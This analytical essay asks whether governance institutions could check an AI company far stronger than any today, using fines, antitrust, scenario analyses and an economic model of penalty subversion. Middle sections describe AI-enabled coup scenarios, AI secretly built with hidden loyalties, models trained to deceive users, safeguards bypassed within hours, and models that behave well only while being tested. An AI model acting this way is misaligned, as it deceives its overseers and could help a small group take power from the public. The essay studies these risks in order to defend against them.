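# Would today's governance institutions hold against companies far more powerful than any that exist?

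## What keeps large companies in check today

A governance institution is a standing body or rule that can make a company act against its own wishes. Examples include courts, regulators, tax authorities, legislatures and a company's own board of directors. These institutions developed alongside companies that were much weaker than the states that governed them. A company could one day be far stronger than any that exists now, for instance a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable AI models of its time) with a wide lead over its rivals. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that huge advantages for a few actors could undermine checks designed for "much more even levels of capabilities".

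### The levers and what each relies on

The most familiar check is the lawsuit. Someone harmed by a company proves in court that the company caused the harm, and the court orders it to pay damages. Lawyers call this liability, and it applies after the harm has happened. For this to work, the victim must know who caused the injury and be able to afford the case. The company must have assets within the court's reach, and officials must be able to seize them if it ignores the judgment.

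A fine works in much the same way, with a regulator in the victim's place. Its deterrent effect is roughly the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If a breach brings in $100 million and the regulator catches one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to make the breach unprofitable on average. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition. That sum was very large by the agency's standards, but it equaled only about eleven days of Amazon's operating profit, which was $80.0 billion for the year (Amazon, 2026).

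Licences and inspections let regulators act before harm occurs. A drug maker may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, and inspectors can later stop production. Delay costs the firm money, so the regulator is in a strong position as long as its inspectors understand what they are inspecting and the public can do without the product in the meantime. The first condition is already in doubt for AI. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, judges that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

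Antitrust law lets courts block a merger, forbid a business practice or break a company up. A break-up makes the company smaller, while a fine only makes one kind of conduct more expensive. Officials have to prove market power, largely from the company's own documents, and pay for a case that may run for years. They also have to want the company to be smaller. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025), a study of how states and AI firms strengthen and weaken each other, lists antitrust among the tools that states use against firms, and shielding firms from antitrust among the ways that states build up national champions.

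Taxation takes a share of profit even from a company that has done nothing wrong. The tax authority has to know how much profit the company made and in which country, and it learns most of this from the company's own accounts. Authorities do collect. At the end of 2025, Amazon booked a charge of $1.1 billion for Italian tax disputes and the settlement of a lawsuit. But the cash it paid in income tax fell from $12.3 billion in 2024 to $8.3 billion in 2025, while its net income rose by 31%. Tax rules, such as those on how fast a firm may write off new equipment, can produce a gap like that without any evasion. Legislators set these rules, so taxation also relies on the company being unable to sway them.

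Criminal law can send a company's executives to prison, and a year in prison is about as bad for the head of a trillion-dollar firm as for the head of a small one. A company's size therefore weakens the deterrent effect of criminal law less than that of fines. Prosecutors need proof of what individuals knew and intended, and they need to be free from the influence of the accused. The police also have to be stronger than whoever guards the accused, which is so reliably true today that hardly anyone thinks about it.

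Corporate law lets directors dismiss the chief executive, and lets shareholders elect the directors and sue them. Where a nonprofit controls a company, a state's attorney general (its chief legal officer) can go to court if the nonprofit abandons its stated purpose. Directors' decisions take effect because banks, registries and courts recognise them, but directors depend on the executives they oversee for most of their information. Shareholders mostly restrain conduct that threatens the value of their shares, and may welcome conduct that harms everyone else.

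Some restraints don't require an official to act. Customers who can buy elsewhere limit what a company can charge or impose, and a rival gives the government a second supplier. Employees can resign, strike, refuse an order or talk to a reporter, and they have leverage because the company needs them. Amazon, for example, takes 1.5 million people to run, according to 80,000 Hours. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, point out that company leaders have also had to rely on boards and senior executives who could turn against them. The press cannot compel anyone, so a court, a board, a legislature or the public has to act on what it publishes.

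Several of these checks acted at once on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in November 2026. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) describes the events. The chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after press reports about his relationship with a former executive of a firm that buys Nvidia's chips. US authorities suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence, though officials disagree about what the evidence shows. The board's chair said the company did not intend to bring Huang back. President Trump publicly pushed for his return, and eleven days after the resignation the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, citing input from senior levels of the US government. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% that day. Congress then questioned Huang for two days, as *Nvidia's $25 million ballroom gift and chips in China* (LaForge, 2026) describes.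 The press and the board had removed the head of one of the world's most valuable companies, but the removal did not last once the president and investors wanted it reversed.

Every public check on companies ultimately depends on officials who can seize property or detain people by force. It also depends on investigators who can find out what a company did, and on a treasury that can pay for the investigation and absorb the loss if the company stops operating. These checks therefore rely on the state being better armed, better informed and richer than the company. Boards and shareholders rely on the state indirectly, because the courts and police must step in if a dismissed executive refuses to leave. Competitors and employees are a partial exception because they exert pressure through what the company needs.

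States can also restrain a company by controlling the resources it needs. Singh and Reuel observe that AI firms depend on electricity grids and chips, and that governments can restrict access to both. They cite a projection that the world's data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double what they use now. A company that needs so much electricity is easy to find, and for now a government can easily shut it down by cutting off its power.

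### Five kinds of power

Stead and Hobbs, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". They discuss economic, political, military and epistemic power, the last meaning control over facts and knowledge. To judge whether an institution would hold against a company, it helps to add indispensability, because it can protect a company that has little of the other four kinds of power.

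| Kind of power | What the company has | What it weakens first |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Money to absorb penalties, outlast opponents in court and buy rivals | Damages, fines, antitrust |
| Informational | Knowledge that regulators lack, or control over what others see and believe | Inspections, taxation, the press |
| Political | Influence over the people who write and enforce the rules | Legislation, prosecution, antitrust |
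| Indispensability | A product or service on which the government relies and which it cannot replace | Licences, and any penalty that would interrupt supply |
| Hard power | The ability to coerce by force, including military and cyber force | Criminal law, and the seizure of assets that backs up every other penalty |

Political power can cost a large company little. Nvidia gave $25 million to President Trump's White House ballroom project, and it earns that much in under an hour at the rate of its latest quarter. According to Occhino, Senator Chuck Schumer has linked the gift to the president's handling of the allegations about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Schumer is a political opponent of the president, and nobody has shown that the gift bought anything. Huang's lobbying did win the president's approval, in January 2026, to sell a more advanced chip to China.

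A company can be indispensable even when it is failing. In 2008 the insurer American International Group had insured so many other institutions against losses that US authorities approved $182.3 billion in assistance to save it from collapse. In *Jensen Huang Faces Congress. Can Washington Afford to Take Him On?*, Averre (2026) sees a similar problem developing with Nvidia, although Nvidia is hugely profitable. The company has up to $118 billion of exposure from guarantees and similar arrangements with its business partners. Retirement accounts hold its shares, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose by 4.7% on the news of Huang's return. Legislators who want to punish such a company have to consider the effect on their voters' savings.

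Hard power is the one of the five that today's companies most clearly lack. Some chartered trading companies of earlier centuries had armies, but no technology firm could hold off the police of a functioning state.

### How large the largest companies are

It is a mistake to convey a technology company's size by comparing its market value with a country's gross domestic product (GDP), though this is the usual way to do it. Singh and Reuel make this comparison when they remark that the valuations of Google, Amazon and OpenAI surpass the GDP of many small countries. Market value is the price, at one moment, of a claim on all the profits that investors expect a company ever to make, while GDP is the value that an economy adds in one year.

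Comparing a company's market value with world output greatly overstates its share of the economy. Apple was worth $5.03 trillion on October 30, 2026 and Nvidia $4.93 trillion, each equal to about 4% of world output, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world's most valuable company* (2026). But Nvidia's profit in its latest quarter was $65.3 billion. At that rate, it would earn about $260 billion in a year, or 0.2% of world output. There is a similar gap for the 500 largest US companies by revenue, which had a combined market value of $55 trillion and a combined annual profit of $2.1 trillion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon beats out Walmart for No. 1 company on Fortune 500* (2026).

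Market value also swings in ways that have little to do with power. Nvidia's market value fell from a peak of about $5.88 trillion to $4.31 trillion on November 9 (IANS, *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears*, 2026). By November 20 the company had slipped to fourth place among US companies (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia stock crash*, 2026), and three days later it gained nearly $1 trillion in a single session. A high share price helps a company borrow and buy other firms, but Nvidia's ability to pay or resist a fine can hardly have changed by a quarter within weeks.

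Revenue is a better yardstick because it is at least a yearly flow, like GDP. 80,000 Hours states that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, and supports this with Walmart's revenue of $680 billion against world GDP of $110 trillion, or about 0.6%. The claim still holds on newer figures. Amazon has since overtaken Walmart, which had topped Fortune's ranking for twelve years (Fortune, 2026). Amazon's sales in 2025 were $716.9 billion, or 0.61% of the $118.2 trillion that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives for world output that year. In the twelve months to September 2026, its sales were about $797 billion, or 0.63% of the output that the IMF projects for 2026.

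Revenue overstates a company's share of GDP, because GDP counts only value added, meaning sales minus what a firm buys from other firms. Amazon's cost of sales, mostly goods and shipping, was $356 billion in 2025, so its share of world output is probably nearer 0.3%. Revenue also overstates the share of the world's 500 largest companies. Their combined revenue of $43.1 trillion equals a little over a third of world GDP. (Brady (2026), in *The Fortune Global 500 gets top-heavy*, writes "two-thirds", which the arithmetic does not support.) Much of that revenue comes from sales by one company to another, so some of the same value is counted several times.

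The 1% line may not last, at least when measured by revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects its cloud computing unit to become a business of more than $1 trillion within five to ten years (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If he means annual sales, and the rest of the company stayed at its 2025 level, Amazon would take in about $1.59 trillion a year, slightly more than 1% of the world output that the IMF projects for 2031 ($1.58 trillion).

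Even so, a rich state is much larger than a company like Amazon. The US federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, about ten times Amazon's sales and nearly ninety times its operating profit. The reverse is true for a small country, and Segal warns that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or AI models in a dispute over tax or regulation.

### More power, or a new kind of power

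One way a company could be vastly more powerful than today's is by having more of the same kind of power. A firm with ten times Amazon's sales, equal to about 6% of world output, might still keep its money in ordinary banks, need its staff, and obey court orders because the police would enforce them. Existing checks would still apply to it, and legislators could strengthen them by raising fines in proportion to revenue and hiring more inspectors. The open question is how large a company could become before these checks began to weaken, and whether institutions could grow fast enough to keep up.

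A company could also have a new kind of power, one that removes what an existing check relies on. A larger fine makes no difference if nobody can collect it. A strike stops nothing if AI systems do the company's work. Ten times as many inspectors would not help a regulator if only the company's own AI is good enough to examine its products for hidden behaviour. A rough test for whether the power is new is whether a much larger budget would let the institution constrain the company again. If it would, the company only has more power of a familiar kind. The boundary is not sharp, since enough money can buy political influence or make a government dependent on the company, and a company might cross it without anyone noticing when it happened.

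No company has crossed either line, so nobody can observe a court trying to enforce a judgment against one that has. Data on existing firms come from conditions in which the checks on them still mostly work, and extending a trend beyond those conditions assumes that it will continue without a break. For a new kind of power, there may be no trend to extend. Stead and Hobbs propose to assess such risks from historical cases, current trends and reasoning about what AI might change. Formal models, laboratory experiments and role-played crises can include conditions that no real company has yet created, but they simplify the institutions that would have to respond.

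## How an AI company could come to outweigh governments

The most detailed accounts of how a company might gain a new kind of power are scenario analyses. Each starts from certain assumptions, such as AI that can do AI research, and works out step by step what would follow. Scenario analyses can show that a route to power is coherent and which steps the conclusion depends on. They are a poor guide to how likely the route is, because nobody has data on most of the steps.

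### From a few months' lead to a state's dependence

The shortest version of the argument comes from Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the claim that people will need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. People will use it to patch software as fast as other AI finds flaws, to catch automated fraud and eventually to stop armed drones. Militaries will come to depend on it too. This part of the argument doesn't favour any one company, because several firms could sell equally good defences.

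Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in AI capabilities for the last couple of years. If progress speeds up once AI does much of the work of AI research, a lead of the same few months would represent far more progress. The leader could then have much more powerful AI than its rivals.

Cotra gives no figures, but we can roughly estimate the effect using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a three-month lead amounts to 3.5 points. If research ran ten times faster, the same lead would amount to 35 points. That is slightly more than the 32-point gap between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out in April 2026.

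Cotra argues that at this point, ordinary institutions and rival AI systems might both be unable to guard against the leader's AI. If the company sells its AI, the police and the military have to rely on that one supplier. If the company keeps its AI to itself, it could use a vast AI workforce that nobody else has to develop weapons that threaten even the US military. Cotra considers the large gap quite likely and the weapons plausible, and says both depend on how fast AI progress accelerates.

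The capability gap between the leading AI company and its rivals is roughly the progress the leader made over the length of its lead. If the lead stays the same number of months, the gap grows while progress accelerates and shrinks if progress slows. The argument therefore depends on how much research speeds up and for how long. The possibility of a slowdown is one reason 80,000 Hours thinks power might stay distributed.

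Followers could also shorten the delay by hiring the leader's staff, copying its methods or using its products for their own research. *A Fable about the future of power*, in the newsletter Transformer, describes how Anthropic tried to prevent the last of these in June 2026. Anthropic's own researchers were using its new model, Claude Fable 5, and the more powerful, unreleased Mythos to automate much of their work. But, citing national security, the company built safeguards into Fable to stop outsiders from using it to develop frontier AI. It hid these safeguards from users at first and disclosed them only after an outcry.

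### Who would control the company's AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. The group could be a company's leaders, but also generals or a head of state. The paper assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and identifies three things that would then make a coup easier.

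One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Today even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and people can refuse. The paper predicts that public pressure will make AI obey the law, especially in the military. But leaders have legitimate authority and everyday reasons to want obedience, and it is hard to specify in advance when a system should refuse. In one example, a company trains AI systems that work as engineers to follow any legal instruction, and its managers reject further ethical limits because these would harm productivity. The systems will then carry out orders that are legal but could help with a coup later.

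A hidden loyalty is harder to deal with. An AI system could appear to serve its customer while advancing someone else's interests. If a company's AI builds the next generation of AI, each generation could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems that governments buy. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their intentions. A 2025 paper described this kind of deception as basic, easy to discover and very difficult to slip into a prominent model unnoticed.

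The remaining factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs could reduce the number of frontier companies, and the leader could extend its lead through the mechanism Cotra describes. Access could also narrow inside the company. Managers may bar most employees from using dangerous capabilities while the chief executive demands an exemption, and AI may replace the researchers who needed access for their work. By one estimate, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of the most capable AI by 2030.

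In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson points out that a company has exclusive access to its own AI by default, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily to get it. But a head of state can openly demand loyal AI systems and claim the authority to do so, whereas a company would have to build in that loyalty secretly. Military equipment would also run on hundreds of specialised AI systems, and contractors and security staff would review their designs. Davidson thinks the company might fail to make these systems secretly loyal, and might not know beforehand whether it would succeed.

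A company could build its own armed force instead of infiltrating the army. In Forethought's scenario, a firm automates its research and then most other work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make small drones and uses the drones against officials. Building a private army today is slow and conspicuous because it takes many people. An automated firm would have no workers to leak the plan, and its factories would have an innocent purpose until the last moment.

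The physical build-up is the weakest part of this scenario. Factories need land, materials and electricity, so a government that recognises the threat in time can stop the build-up, as long as it can still cut off the company's power supply. One reply is that a coup may need only a small force. Historically, a few battalions have been enough when they could keep other troops from intervening. Davidson explains in the AXRP interview that a larger army wins only if its members know that most of the others will resist, and that a fast attack can prevent them from finding out.

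### What would make such power last

A company could gain this much power and lose it again. Stead and Hobbs therefore use the term "extreme AI-driven power concentration" only when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Power can build up gradually, through a lead that reinforces itself, or rapidly, if AI that improves AI sets off an accelerating loop. It can also change hands instantly if someone hacks an AI system or seizes it by force. Power depends on hardware as well as software. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia made 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's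 AI computing power. A company can therefore lead in models while depending on others for the hardware to run them. Anthropic, for instance, leases chips from Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The authors name several ways in which power could become entrenched:

- Loyal AI replaces the officials and executives whom a leader used to need.
- People lose leverage when AI does their work, including the work of soldiers.
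- Rivals cannot close the gap.
- AI systems preserve a leader's values after the leader has died.
- Society can no longer function without the company's systems.

The last of these could happen without any plan to seize power, because customers and governments would bring it about one purchase at a time.

### How the checks would fail

A government that relied on the company for defence would find it extremely hard to do without, because shutting down its only protection against hackers would harm the government first. Even if the AI were loyal, officials would have to bargain with a supplier that can delay an update. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI supplies AI advisers to the council that oversees US AI development. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped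 without anyone using force.

Regulation might also be too slow. If AI research ran ten times faster, the field would progress as much during a four-year antitrust case as it would in forty years at today's pace. Elections held every few years could lose much of their influence for the same reason.

Governance mechanisms would probably weaken at different rates as AI advances. Liability is likely to weaken early, because it is harder to prove who caused a harm when an autonomous system had many contributors. Testing also scales badly, because the range of things a system might do grows faster than testers' capacity to check them. Limits on computing power should last longer, because data centres are physical and hard to hide, though better algorithms let a company do more with the same chips. Self-regulation can work well at first, when companies know their products best, but break down when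 competition becomes intense. Nobody has measured these rates, so this order is a judgement. If it is roughly right, governments will have to replace some checks while others still work, and some checks that work well today may not be reliable later.

Regulators may not know what AI models a company has. Companies use their models internally for months before release, and as of April 2025, according to Forethought, nothing required them to disclose publicly what those models could do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It gives figures on how much of the AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These figures are useful, but a company that publishes them voluntarily can stop at any time.

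The company might finally have force of its own, which is the most speculative failure and the most complete one.

### How far apart the leading companies are

One objection is that rival companies stay close in capability, so a government can always turn to another supplier. Measurements from 2026 support the first part of this objection. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models of the time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones.

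| Comparison | Distance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) and Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 2 index points, or just under two months at 14 points a year | Lee |
| Best open-weight and best closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 index points | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight and best closed models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
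| Chinese and US models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The conversion between points and months is rough. At 14 points a year, eight points would be about seven months, but the measured lag of open-weight models is four months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a range of 158 to 169, so a two-point difference is weak evidence of who is ahead.

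Leads have also been short. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were tied for first, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). People who compare models' answers side by side also see little difference. In March 2026, 22 points separated the best models of the top four companies on a chess-style rating (Stanford HAI, 2026), so the first would win about 53% of comparisons with the fourth. The leader also varies by subject. Lee finds GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering.

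A government that had a dispute with one AI company today could therefore switch to another and lose very little. But these figures don't refute Cotra, who assumes that the leaders are a few months apart. The question is whether AI is advancing further in those few months than it used to. Epoch AI finds a straight-line trend since September 2024, which is no sign of a runaway loop. If Cotra is right, the line should steepen once AI does much of the research, while the delay between companies stays about the same.

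Evidence on how close AI is to replacing researchers is mixed. Hong tested six models, including the two leading ones, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Those tasks include designing graphics and drafting short research articles, so they are only a loose guide to how well AI can do AI research. Transformer, however, quotes an Anthropic employee who had "barely written a line of code since fable".

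Public comparisons also miss models that companies have not released. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve of their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that laboratories rarely share such data. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of the second stage, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two companies' models could have equal loss and still differ widely in capability.

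Another objection is that capabilities spread, and no company can monopolise defence if anyone can download a model almost as good as the leader's. But while a four-month lag is short today, if progress were ten times faster it would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The longer lag in cybersecurity is more worrying, because hacking is one of the abilities that would matter most in a conflict between a company and a state. And if a company keeps its best model to itself, outsiders can't test it or copy its behaviour.

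### Nationalisation, and why a lead is not yet a catastrophe

Governments might take control of AI companies before becoming dependent on them. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, considers partial or full nationalisation much more likely than company rule. The executive branch would then control the release of models and influence the values that developers train into them. States have a motive to nationalise AI companies and, for now, the force to do it. Transformer reports that President Trump proposed in June 2026 that the US government take equity stakes in AI companies, and that at least a dozen Republican offices in Congress opposed him. A minority stake would fall far short of control, but the proposal suggests that a government may respond to a powerful company by trying to own part of it.

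The possibility of nationalisation is a good objection to the forecast of company rule, but it does less to remove the worry about unchecked power, because nationalisation moves the power without dividing it. Forethought argues that a single national project would have no equally capable rival to check its AI for hidden loyalties and no competitors to push it into sharing, and that the whole government would depend on one supplier. It advises against centralising AI development unless other risks require it, such as a reckless race between companies or the theft of models by foreign states. 80,000 Hours also warns that more oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves.

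Nationalisation and company rule can also blend. In the Apex AI scenario, the government consolidates AI development, but Apex uses its early lead to secure three of the nine seats on the council and supplies the systems the council runs on. A government that already relies on a company for its security would need the cooperation of the company's own staff and AI to take it over. Nationalisation therefore looks feasible early on, but much less so once the government relies on the company.

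Even a very large gap does not by itself lead to disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express a related gap as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do at time *t*, and the second for society's capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. If AI capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. It may still leave enough margin for safety, while a gap that stays constant may already be unsafe. Neither quantity has an agreed unit. For people to lose power permanently, they would also have to lose every realistic way of getting it back, and that needs a separate argument.

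Stead and Hobbs's account of entrenchment shows how power could become permanent, but not that it would. A weaker claim is enough to show that governance institutions would fail, because a regulator that cannot enforce a fine has failed even if everyone stays free and prosperous.

### Remedies, and whether they survive a growing gap

Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally. Rivals, auditors and government agencies could then buy the same AI that the company's researchers have. Rivals would also get the leading company's best research tool, so its lead would grow more slowly. But a company with more data centres could still be more powerful, because it could run more copies of the model than its customers can afford.

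Some models may be too dangerous to sell freely. Safeguards offer only limited protection. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute bypassed those on Claude Fable 5 within hours. A Forethought proposal would vary access by capability, sharing skill in strategy widely, giving hacking tools first to those who protect critical systems, and having several government bodies oversee weapons development. A rule with such exceptions is more realistic but easier to abuse, because the company knows best which of its models are dangerous. The company is also more tempted to hide a model the further that model is ahead of everyone else's.

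Cotra's other proposal is to train AI to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this. Such AI would refuse to take part in a coup even if everyone in charge wanted one. But in a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what is legal. Some steps towards a coup, such as building a hidden loyalty into an AI, may also break no law, so Forethought calls for separate rules against them. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that programming military robots to obey the president might be legal under current law.

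As a company's rivals fall behind, outsiders become less able to check that its model follows the law, even though a model trained to do so does not become less law-abiding. Auditors whose own AI is much weaker may miss a hidden loyalty in the model, and a model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over.

Sharing control among several parties has the opposite weakness. It is easy to check and works well while companies are closely matched, but it is hard to sustain once one is far ahead. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, so that no single developer could disable or take over a decisive share of the force. If one developer is far ahead, the military must either accept worse equipment or let the rule lapse, and fear of a foreign rival would push it towards letting the rule lapse. Using several contractors would also offer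 little protection if they all designed their weapons with the same company's AI. Cotra acknowledges another drawback of keeping several companies level, which is that in a tight race each has less time to make sure its AI stays under human control.

Most of these remedies need someone outside the company to verify compliance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent test of this. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. This arrangement is still much better than none, but it depends on the company being willing to let evaluators in.

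Verification is most reliable when the auditor does not need to be as clever as the company. Forethought suggests that different teams should control different stages of development, and that companies should store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places so that anyone can detect later tampering. Counting chips and measuring electricity use do not require advanced AI either. Davidson observes that a new test on a stored copy of a model might reveal a hidden loyalty years later. If a law required companies to deposit copies with an independent body, an executive hiding such a loyalty would have to evade future tests as well as present ones.

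Leaders seeking power could remove some of these protections. A chief executive acting alone can weaken an internal security rule more easily than cancel a government contract or an outside regulator's authority. Researchers at Forethought hope that many people would seize power only if it were easy, in which case even removable safeguards would prevent some attempts. They want protections in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

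Slowing the acceleration would address the capability gap more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but thinks basing limits on loss alone has drawbacks. The proposal relies on each company keeping its promise. The leading company would have the most to gain from breaking its promise just as AI began to speed up research, and without outside verification, its rivals might learn of the breach only from the size of its lead.

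## Economic models: when penalties stop working on large firms

A fine deters a firm only if its expected cost outweighs the gain from a breach, which sets a minimum for effective fines. The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer added a maximum in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2001). In their model, a firm can spend money to escape a penalty and does so whenever that costs less than paying it, so a fine larger than the cost of escape fails. Larger firms need larger fines, so the minimum rises as a firm grows, and once it exceeds the maximum, no fine works.

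### The model

The firm decides whether to take a precaution against accidents, such as fitting guards to its machines. The scale of its activity is S. The precaution costs C per unit of activity, or SC in total, and an accident does harm worth SD. The chance of an accident is P₁ without the precaution and P₂ with it. Society gains from the precaution because (P₁ − P₂)D is greater than C. But for a share πα of firms, the precaution is a waste of money, because they have accidents with probability Pα whether or not they take it. Regulators can't tell which firms these are.

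Under strict liability, the firm pays a fine, F, after any accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it skipped the precaution and then had an accident. Under input regulation, inspectors check for the precaution whether or not there has been an accident, and they catch and fine a firm that skipped it with probability p.

Each regime has a smallest fine that works. Under input regulation, the firm compares the cost of the precaution, SC, with the average cost of going without it, pF. Under negligence, going without costs P₁F on average. Strict liability needs a larger fine still, because a careful firm sometimes has accidents and pays for those too, so the precaution saves it only (P₁ − P₂)F. The firm therefore takes the precaution if

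$$F_{\text{regulation}} \ge \frac{SC}{p}, \qquad F_{\text{negligence}} \ge \frac{SC}{P_1}, \qquad F_{\text{strict}} \ge \frac{SC}{P_1-P_2}.$$

Glaeser and Shleifer assume that p is greater than P₁. Inspectors can spot a missing fire exit on any day, while a court hears about it only after a fire. Regulation therefore needs the smallest fine of the three.

But the firm can put pressure on an official by smearing them, complaining to their superiors, dragging out the case or funding political opponents. The official gains something from enforcing the law, such as a promotion or a clear conscience, and gives up once the firm's pressure outweighs that gain. The cost of subversion, X, is the least the firm must spend to make the official give up. If the fine is larger than X, the firm spends X instead and skips the precaution.

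A workable fine must therefore be at least as large as the amounts above and no larger than X. Those amounts grow with S while X stays the same, so each regime fails at some size. Suppose C = 1, inspectors catch half of all violators (p = 0.5), the precaution cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, and X = 1,000. The smallest workable fine is then 2S under regulation, 10S under negligence and 20S under strict liability.

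| Scale (S) | Smallest fine, input regulation | Smallest fine, negligence | Smallest fine, strict liability | What works if X = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 400 | 800 | All three |
| 80 | 160 | 800 | 1,600 | Negligence and input regulation |
| 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Input regulation only |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | Nothing |

Strict liability stops working above a scale of 50, negligence above 100 and regulation above 500.

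Regulation keeps working longest as firms grow, but it is the crudest of the three. Suppose half of all firms gain nothing from the precaution (πα = 0.5), these firms have an 8% chance of an accident, and D = 50. With no rule, accidents cost society 4.5 per unit of activity on average. Regulation reduces the total cost of accidents and precautions only to 4.25, because every firm has to buy the precaution, including the half that don't need it. Strict liability reduces the total to 3.75, because only the firms that benefit from the precaution buy it. Negligence does equally well if the fine is large enough to make those firms buy the precaution but small enough that the others would rather risk paying the fine. At S = 80, that means a fine between 800 and 1,000. If the other firms' chance of an accident were above 10%, no fine would meet both conditions, and negligence would be as wasteful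 as regulation. If D were below 40, regulation would cost more than it saved.

### The limit that better detection cannot remove

Better inspections help only up to a point. If inspectors caught every violator, the smallest fine that could deter violations would equal SC, the cost of the precaution. A firm with S above X/C, which is 1,000 in the example, would still find it cheaper to escape the fine than to obey.

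Larger fines don't help either. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that governments could save on investigations by catching few offenders and punishing them very heavily. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model this backfires, because a heavier penalty gives the offender more reason to subvert the penalty. Their example is the fugitive financier Marc Rich, who apparently offered $100 million to settle the charges against him. The US Justice Department refused because it wanted him to stand trial. President Clinton pardoned him after Rich's former wife donated to Clinton's presidential library. Glaeser and Shleifer treat the donation as the price of the pardon, though no court found that it was.

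The pair built the model to explain why the United States moved much of its control of business from courts to regulators between 1887 and 1917. In their account, firms grew, S rose, and the law moved from strict liability to negligence and then to regulation, as the model predicts. They applied the model's last step, from regulation to no control at all, to weak states. Under part (a) of their Proposition 1, leaving firms alone is the only feasible option when X/S is below C/p. One of their examples is Russia's anti-monopoly commission of 1992, which could not stand up to large enterprises and drew up lists of bakeries instead. In Russia X was low, but X/S also falls if S rises, so their proposition also implies that no fine can bind a sufficiently large firm.

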